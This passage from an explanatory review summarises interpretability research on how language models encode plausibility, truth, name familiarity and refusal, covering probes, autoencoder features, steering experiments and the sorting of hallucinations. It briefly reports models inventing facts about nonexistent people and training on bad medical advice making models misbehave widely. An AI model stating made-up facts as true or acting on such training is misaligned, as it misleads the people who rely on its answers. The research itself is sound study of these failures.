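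They paired closely matched sentences from two categories, recorded the activation at each sentence's final full stop, and averaged the differences within pairs. This is the mass-mean method applied to pairs, and it gives one vector for each of the six combinations of categories. To classify a new pair, such as one probable and one impossible sentence, they took the dot product of each activation with the vector and checked whether the probable sentence scored higher, as it would half the time by chance.

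The sentences used to build the vectors came from *Shades of Zero*, which estimated that sentences from all four categories are about equally frequent in natural text. A model therefore can't sort them simply by how often it has seen them. Lepori and colleagues then tested the vectors on three other datasets, some of them designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" contains related words but makes no sense, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely odd. Other pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

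The comparison method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence and predicts that the sentence with the higher total is more plausible. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat this method for every pair of categories in the test data, sometimes by a wide margin. The advantage held on the misleading pairs too. So these models contain information about plausibility that we can't recover from the probability of the sentence alone.

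In smaller models the vectors were less reliable, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. The exact threshold doesn't deserve much weight, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, a family from 2019, and better training in the newer models may explain part of the change. The distinctions appeared in the same order with increasing size, depth and training time: first inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

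The vectors also follow human judgments quite closely. Lepori and colleagues used three of them, taken from Gemma-2-9B, to predict what share of people would call an event possible:

| Someone is about to ... | People who called it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
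| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison slightly favours the vectors, because they provide three numbers for the prediction, while sentence probability provides only one. Still, sentence probability hardly distinguishes five hours without sleep from five years without sleep.

Plausibility differs from attestation, as the fifth row shows. Only about half the people thought that someone could stay awake for five days, but the American student Randy Gardner stayed awake for 11 days in the winter of 1963–64, and a sleep researcher observed part of the attempt. Plausible events with no record or witness are much more common. Most of the test sentences are about an unnamed "someone", so no source could confirm them. A model could have excellent plausibility vectors and no information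 about whether a reported event took place.

### Unusual wording

A truth signal could be distinct from likelihood and still depend on it in another way, by fading when a sentence looks unlike the training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging them in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity,

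perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/20, the statement's perplexity is 20. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in those data, so it is a reasonable measure of how familiar the wording is.

Three methods separated true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, collected by Azaria and Mitchell. Two were probes, one linear and the other a small neural network. The third asked the model whether the statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers. All three became less accurate as perplexity rose, with slopes between −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for asking the model.

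With the neural-network probe, the decline was steepest on MMLU exam questions (−1.76), then on OpenBookQA's science questions (−0.77). It was gentler on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions (−0.47) and on the True-False data. These numbers are best used for ranking the datasets. The researchers call them standardised slopes, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor cannot go below −1, so it isn't clear how much lost AUROC a value of −1.76 represents.

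The study is informative because the researchers trained a new probe on each altered version of the data. A probe trained only on clean sentences could fail on sentences with typos just because the typos shifted all the activations in some direction, even if true and false statements remained as far apart as before. A probe trained on the altered sentences can adjust to such a shift. If it also does badly, truth has become harder to read from those activations, at least for that type of probe.

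Earlier probes trained only on affirmative sentences had failed badly on negated ones, but the retrained neural network lost no accuracy on negated True-False statements. The information was evidently still present, and the earlier probes had used the wrong direction to read it.

The effect of typos is harder to interpret, because a typo in a city's name can remove information the reader needs. The Yoda sentences are cleaner evidence because they keep the words and mainly change their order. Accuracy fell as perplexity rose there too. Translation barely raised perplexity, yet it lowered accuracy more than that small rise would predict. Machine translation can introduce errors, but the result also suggests that perplexity does not capture everything that makes wording unfamiliar to a model.

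The probes were not much more robust on larger models or on questions the model had answered correctly. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had the steepest decline (−1.53), and Gemma-3-4B had the gentlest (−0.07). Overfitting may partly explain this, because larger models have higher-dimensional activations, which probes overfit more easily. Asking the model directly became slightly more robust with size. On MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly, the probes started from a higher AUROC but declined at about the same rate.

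The researchers altered true and false statements in the same way, so unusual wording does not by itself favour either label. The results are better interpreted as unusual wording adding noise to the truth signal than as evidence that the signal measures likelihood.

### Plausible falsehoods

Many of the false statements in the True-False data are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced them with falsehoods that were likely according to the model. For each true statement, they put every alternative answer in the dataset into the same sentence and measured the perplexity of each result. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. They then sampled a false version with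 a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring lower values.

The new false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that measured only likelihood should have done no better than chance. On the five topics tested, probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B classified 83% of the original statements correctly. The same type of probe, still trained on the original data, got 74% on the new statements, and training on the new data raised this to 77%. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 92% to 89% for cities and from 79% to 58% for animals, though the 58% is imprecise because there were only 116 statements about animals. In the older model OPT-6.7B, the best average on the new statements was 65%.

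So likelihood accounted for only part of the original accuracy. Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because perplexity is a doubtful measure of plausibility. They noticed that models consistently gave certain endings lower perplexity, whatever the subject of the sentence. A false statement may therefore be likely because it ends in a common phrase, even if it wouldn't fool a person.

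In their other experiment, Servedio and colleagues used answers that the models wrote themselves. Each model answered questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection ten times each, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers as right or wrong. The researchers kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, and trained and tested probes on the answers to those questions. The probes did poorly, with average accuracy of 56% to 59% for Llama-2-7B and 55% to 58% for OPT-6.7B, depending on the layer. Adjusting the cutoff between true and false did not help much. Results were similar on two other question collections.

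One explanation is that the models had no settled answer for a probe to find. Servedio and colleagues chose these questions because they assumed that a model that is right half the time has some knowledge of the fact, but it may just be guessing between two candidates. Some of the errors may also come from a strong learned link between the subject and the wrong answer. Either way, the result matters in practice because users would most want a warning on uncertain questions. The result comes from two fairly small models released in 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better.

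### What an era believed

Some falsehoods are more than plausible because the best sources of their time supported them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such claims to study models that play historical figures. For each of 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false claims the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected "era-false" statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

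When Sturgeon and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be one of these people, the truth probe's scores at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement. The average drop was 1.88 for era-false statements but only 0.91 for era-believed ones, a difference they call a protection gap. The gap was 0.88 when they evoked the character through biographical questions and answers instead of an instruction. Part of that gap has little to do with the character, since neutral facts in the same format produced a gap of 0.33.

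The gap does not mean that the model came to represent the old beliefs as true. Even after further training on 300 in-character answers, those beliefs scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, up only 0.05 from before that training. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. When the model asserted one of the old beliefs and was then told that many experts disagreed, it maintained the claim only 14% of the time.

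More intensive training had larger effects. Open Character Training, a method that trains a character's worldview into the model's weights, raised the truth-probe scores of statements believed in the character's era by about 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift came from training on bad medical advice, which was not meant to create a historical character but is known to make models misbehave much more widely. It raised the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. A truth probe can therefore measure changes in what a model treats as true, and a convincing performance is not enough to cause such a change.

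The truth probe might still partly measure what people of some era would endorse. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosines can mislead, so the average scores on the truth probe are better evidence. Statements that were true in both periods scored +0.41, era-believed ones −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97. If endorsement raised the truth score, the era-believed statements would have scored higher than the era-false ones, but they scored slightly lower.

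The meaning of the other direction is less certain. Claude wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, and words like "aether" and "phlogiston" appear mainly in discussions of abandoned theories. The probe may have learned to recognise outdated doctrine rather than what Darwin would have said.

We would also expect the low truth scores if the probe measured present-day consensus, since most modern texts that mention the aether describe it as a mistake. Separating truth from consensus would require false statements that today's best sources support, and although such statements probably exist, nobody can yet identify them.

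## How models register known and unknown names

Truth probes read a whole claim, but a model has something to go on as soon as it reaches the end of a name. If Surat appeared in thousands of training passages and Norminsk in none, the activations might differ before anyone says anything about either place. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested how much a name reveals by itself. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled and averaged these into one vector z, and trained a probe of the form

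predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z),

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The target was the share of questions about that person or thing that the model answers correctly. Pythia-12B, for example, got 67% of 12 questions about George Washington right.

The probe's predictions for new names correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, so they explain less than half of the variation in accuracy. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, so the scores reflect what a model has learned and not just how famous a subject is.

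Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used a similar probe on Polish names and found that familiarity can be a matter of degree. Among real names, the probe's scores rose with Wikipedia page views in models adapted to Polish (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), but hardly at all in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 (at most 0.11). Further training on Polish text seems to explain the difference, since the correlation was 0.28 in PLLuM-12B but only 0.10 in the model it was built from.

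### Finding features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition without training a probe. They searched the features of sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2.

To decide which names a model knows, researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. "Known" therefore means that the model can recall facts about the name, which requires more than having seen it in training. The sorting is imperfect because a model can guess a fact correctly or know only facts that the prompts didn't cover.

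Ferrando and colleagues then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. For a known-entity feature, they computed

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

and for an unknown-entity feature they swapped the two shares. A feature that merely detects basketball stars would do well on players and badly on everything else, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those are not specific to names.

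In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best features rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best features also came from the middle layers in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Early layers had features that worked for some types of name, while features that worked for all four types appeared later.

In sentences about Beatles songs, the top known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men" and Michael Jordan from "Michael Joordan". "Turquoise" and "submarine" are both ordinary words, so the model must be responding to the combination.

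The forum post *Localising recognition* describes how a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, might check combinations of tokens. One neuron in its first layer is active on familiar pairs. A large part of the neuron's input comes from an attention head that attends almost entirely to the previous token when the pair is familiar, and spreads its attention over several tokens when it isn't. The researchers used an approximation of this check to list the pairs GPT-2 recognises. The list included "Tom Brady" and "stock market", but also "Pope Anna" and "Samsung Davis". It also included "Bruce Wayne", so a fictional name can pass the check.

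Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have known. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. The unknown-entity feature was active more often in both models, as expected, but in Gemma 2 2B it was inactive on almost half of the titles.

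Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity on ordinary web text and the probability the model had given to each token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and 0.000 for the unknown-entity one. They tested this because an unfamiliar name is also an improbable string of tokens, so the features might have been tracking only likelihood.

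The low correlation is less reassuring than it looks for the known-entity feature, which is active on only 0.6% of tokens and so can hardly correlate strongly with anything. If we treat the feature as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens that activate it are, on average, nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. A comparison restricted to names would have been a better test. The result for the unknown-entity feature is more convincing, although Ferrando and colleagues note that the tokens that activate it tend to be somewhat less predictable.

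### From recognition to refusal

Gemma 2 has a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, whose further training included examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version with features from autoencoders trained on the base version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The 2B model then refused almost every time. When they removed the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, the model refused much less often.

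Steering could also make the model refuse or answer questions about individual names. With the unknown-entity direction added, the model refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. It normally refuses to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the known-entity direction added, it made up an answer. On average, though, the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B.

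The pushes were large, around twice the length of the activation itself. Ferrando and colleagues show how the model's answer to a question about where the player Leo Barnhorst was born changes with the strength of the push. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it described Barnhorst as a soccer player, and at 1,100 it got his name wrong and linked him to baseball. So a stronger push does not simply make the model more cautious.

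The newer Gemma-4-12B responded more evenly to steering. When Brzezinka moved its activations along one familiarity direction at a single layer, refusals rose from 24% to 100% on well-known Polish names and fell from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. Without steering, the model refused to describe only a few famous athletes, most of whom had low familiarity scores.

Features from the base model control refusals in the chat model, which suggests that pretraining produces the signal separating known names from unknown ones and chat training connects it to refusals. The signal is already useful for predicting text, since a page about a famous player continues differently from a page about someone absent from the training data. Connecting an existing signal to refusals is also easier than building a new detector. Steering experiments cannot show how the connection formed, but the direction probably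 plays some part in refusals in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how recognizing a name affects the recall of facts about it. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. With Kawhi Leonard, for instance, one later head promotes "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

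The researchers compared each direction with ten random features to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The known-entity direction raised average attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B it beat only one, though the second-best unknown-entity feature worked much better. Weaker attention would explain why fewer facts reach the answer, but not why a model refuses instead of guessing.

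### A default refusal that recognition suppresses

Anthropic proposed an explanation in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how features activate or suppress each other on a particular prompt. They began with Michael Batkin, a name that sounds made up. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

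In the second case, sports-related features still pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features active in almost any user-assistant conversation switch on this group, so the model tends to refuse by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. In a question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball".

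The researchers tested this account by changing how active the features were. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

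The same circuit plausibly explains false answers about half-known names. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the question about Jordan, and these held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. It had apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall his papers, so it guessed one from his field. This is a single case, but it shows how a familiar name can lead a model to guess instead of refusing.

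Kazei (2026) concluded in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, so refusal is not the default in every model. Kazei gave the model 784 questions, including some about obscure older facts and many about events after its training data ended. It answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. All of the refusals were on questions about recent events. The model never refused a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Kazei also found no autoencoder feature that marked wrong answers as a group.

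The feature may be missing because of a limit in that autoencoder or that model. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extracted directions associated with made-up facts about unknown names, and used them to steer models' behaviour.

Kazei's steering results also suggest caution in counting refusals. Steering the model towards refusal made 97% of previously wrong answers open with a typical refusal phrase such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such a phrase, without changing its activations, worked about as well. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. Each group had only 30 questions, but the results show fairly clearly that the direction controls how an answer begins and does not supply the facts. Ferrando and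 colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so some of the responses they counted may also have gone on to give an answer.

### The replication on Qwen3.6-27B

If recognition features control refusals, they might also be useful for calibration, so that a model declines the questions it can't answer correctly and answers the rest. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino tried this with Qwen3.6-27B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B.

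The recognition signal was present and again strongest in the middle layers. The best single autoencoder feature separated known from unknown names across types with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% CI 0.731 to 0.898), and a linear probe reached 0.887 (95% CI 0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino found no statistically significant difference between the two. The feature has the advantage that people can interpret it, but a simple probe is at least as good a detector.

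Steering with that one feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Vicentino then switched off 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. With Claude judging the answers, wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. Without this check, the intervention could easily have passed for a success, because its effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of switching off random sets of the same size.

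The comparison with random features shows that the chosen 200 affect the model's behaviour, but not whether the change is an improvement. The share of responses that were neither right nor wrong, presumably mostly refusals and evasions, fell from 30% to 23%, so the model seems to have become more likely to answer without having any more facts to draw on. Kazei's push away from refusal had much the same result. A calibration method has to reduce wrong answers while keeping correct ones, and only grading the answers can show whether it does. Only 8% of this model's responses were correct to begin with, which also left little room to see a benefit on known names.

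### Why recognising a name is not enough

A signal at the end of a name cannot indicate whether the claim that follows is true. In "Surat is in India" and "Surat is in Peru", the activations at "Surat" are identical, because information in this kind of model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Even a perfect detector of known names would therefore give both sentences the same score. At best, the signal can indicate how likely the model is to have relevant knowledge, which a later computation has to compare with the claim.

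A model's activations can differ sharply between known and unknown names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 names. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all four models. A simpler measure, based on how concentrated the activations are in a few neurons, scored between 0.95 and 1.00. It also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings.

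Answers about the famous athletes were much less impressive. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and had Claude grade them, strictly and then more leniently:

| Model | Famous athletes with all five answers correct, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

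The strict figures partly reflect answers cut off by the length limit. But many errors were real. The models often identified the athlete correctly but added an achievement that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Recognition was close to perfect even in the smallest model, while accuracy depended heavily on model size.

The models also almost never used the signal to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. A model can therefore distinguish known from unknown names very accurately internally and still describe a person who doesn't exist.

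Within the famous group, activations were much less reliable for predicting which answers were right. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the 11B model, but results varied between models and grading thresholds, and one probe did worse than its chance benchmark. Sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings differed reached an AUROC of up to 0.87. Ferrando and colleagues had similar trouble finding a feature that predicts errors instead of unknown names. The best such feature in an earlier Gemma chat model is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and it separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.73.

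*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models trained to refuse learn to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects much more readily than questions they get wrong about well-known ones.

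## False answers built on real associations

Barack Obama lived in Chicago for many years and taught law there, so his name and the city's appear together in many texts. A model that has learned this association can correctly complete "Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association could also lead it to complete "Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false because he was born in Honolulu. As with the claims about Surat, recognising the name is not enough to tell the true answer from the false one.

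The example is slightly altered from one in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang and colleagues. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a true sentence, but he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The paper calls a false answer an associated hallucination when the model produces it from a strong learned link with the subject. If a model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

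### From the subject to the answer

The distinction builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that recall usually takes three steps. First, the small neural networks in the early layers add related information at the last token of the subject. When the researchers translated GPT-J's activation at "Joe Montana" into words, the top ones included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's activation.

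To locate these transfers, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the main effect in earlier layers.

They studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, but the three steps don't guarantee a correct answer. If Obama's activation strongly promotes "Chicago" and the prompt asks for a city, the same steps can produce "Chicago" even when it is wrong. Errors that aren't based on a real association may have a different source. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that attend to the relation but very little to the subject, and promote many answers of the right type. Such heads could produce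 "Portland" for a person who wasn't in the model's training data, although preliminary results suggest that they depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Sorting the errors

Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The Obama pair is therefore an illustration and not part of their data. For each prompt, they compared the model's normal output distribution, P, with its output when they blocked attention to the subject, Q. Their measure of the change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

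JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

and the sums run over all possible next tokens. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. They took the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold, and counted a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was higher.

Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. These labels are rough, because a large change in the output when the subject is blocked shows that the output depends on the subject, but not that the model has learned a link between the subject and that answer. For example, a model could invent a father for an unfamiliar person by reusing the surname, and blocking the subject would change that output too.

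The researchers then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
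| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Checking whether several sampled answers agree had the same weakness. In Llama, its AUROC was 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

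A detector's average score can hide this. The AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its values for each kind, weighted by how common they are. If a single detector scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the others, its score on Llama's errors would be

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89.

The mix of errors depends on how popular the subject is. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up about three in ten mistakes. People probably ask more about well-known subjects, where a detector would miss the most errors.

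Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It refused prompts it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%, so a refusal did not help separate associated errors from correct answers. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

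### How much the sorting builds in

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. They acknowledge that their method guarantees part of the evidence. They sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so attention to the subject was bound to matter more for associated errors.

As an independent check, they corrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, and again found similar effects for correct answers and associated errors. Corrupting the subject is a less independent test than it looks, because information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention. If cutting that path changes the output, damaging its source usually will too. The link with popularity is better evidence, since page views weren't used in the sorting. The size of the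 subject's activations is also better evidence. It was nearly the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers of Llama.

Selection also partly explains the low detection scores, because errors chosen for resembling correct answers on one internal measure are likely to resemble them on related measures. The best probe still has an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations separate associated errors from correct answers to some extent.

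A stronger test controls the associations directly. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and gave each six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose the attribute at random. They then trained small models on texts about some of these people. As ρ increased, probes, attention scores and measures based on output probabilities all became worse at detecting hallucinations. The same happened when they taught an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, about the invented people. Training models to say "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well at high ρ, and larger models were no more robust.

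For real questions, Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question's entities are associated with the model's answer. They divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either, then sorted answers from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B into five groups by this measure. Detection got steadily worse as the association grew stronger, and in the top group most methods did barely better than chance.

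These experiments did not sort errors by attention, but they support the idea that associations hide errors. However, the invented associations are closer to stereotypes than to the link between Obama and Chicago. They let a model guess something about an unfamiliar person from a surname, whereas the Obama error mixes up two facts about someone the model has learned a lot about.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

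Many probes nevertheless detect wrong answers well on ordinary question sets. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where these probes' information comes from, using 12 models and four sets of questions. For example, when a model gives "Columbia" as the capital of South Carolina, the probe reads the activation around that word. The researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina". They called the case question-anchored if the probe's output changed and answer-anchored if it didn't.

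Two further tests supported the division. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of a correctly answered question, the probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases. When they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, predictions hardly changed in answer-anchored cases.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that models use the question when they have the relevant knowledge and otherwise rely on patterns in the answer. However, their sorting rule could produce part of this result. If blocking the question made the probe reject almost every answer, the answers it had previously accepted would count as question-anchored, and those it had already rejected would count as answer-anchored. Since a decent probe accepts mostly correct answers, the question-anchored group would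 be more accurate even if all the probe's outputs came from one mechanism. The test with replaced subjects is less open to this objection because it uses only correct answers.

An answer can carry information about its truth even without its question, possibly because models word guesses differently from answers they know. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a classifier using only ten features of an answer's visible text matched or beat probes on activations when they tested both on new material. A signal that depends on the answer alone could therefore be useful without reflecting any knowledge of the fact.

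Separating the two kinds of case is still useful in practice. On PopQA questions, an ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.89. Using a separate probe for each kind raised this to 0.92, and adjusting the attention from the answer to the question raised it to 0.94.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

A model that outputs "Chicago" might still have activations that favour "Honolulu". The idea of such hidden knowledge grew out of studies in which probes judged answers more accurately than the model's output did. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines why probes and outputs disagree in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, the probe for GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time and the model's output 50.4%. On yes-no questions from BoolQ, the difference was less than one percentage point.

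CREAK was the only dataset with many cases where the model's output was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right. On the other datasets, disagreements mostly arose because one of the two was uncertain, or because each did better on different questions. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had been trained on many labelled examples and the models had received none. After further training on correct answers, GPT2-XL did better than its probe on two of the three datasets.

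Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a stricter definition. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

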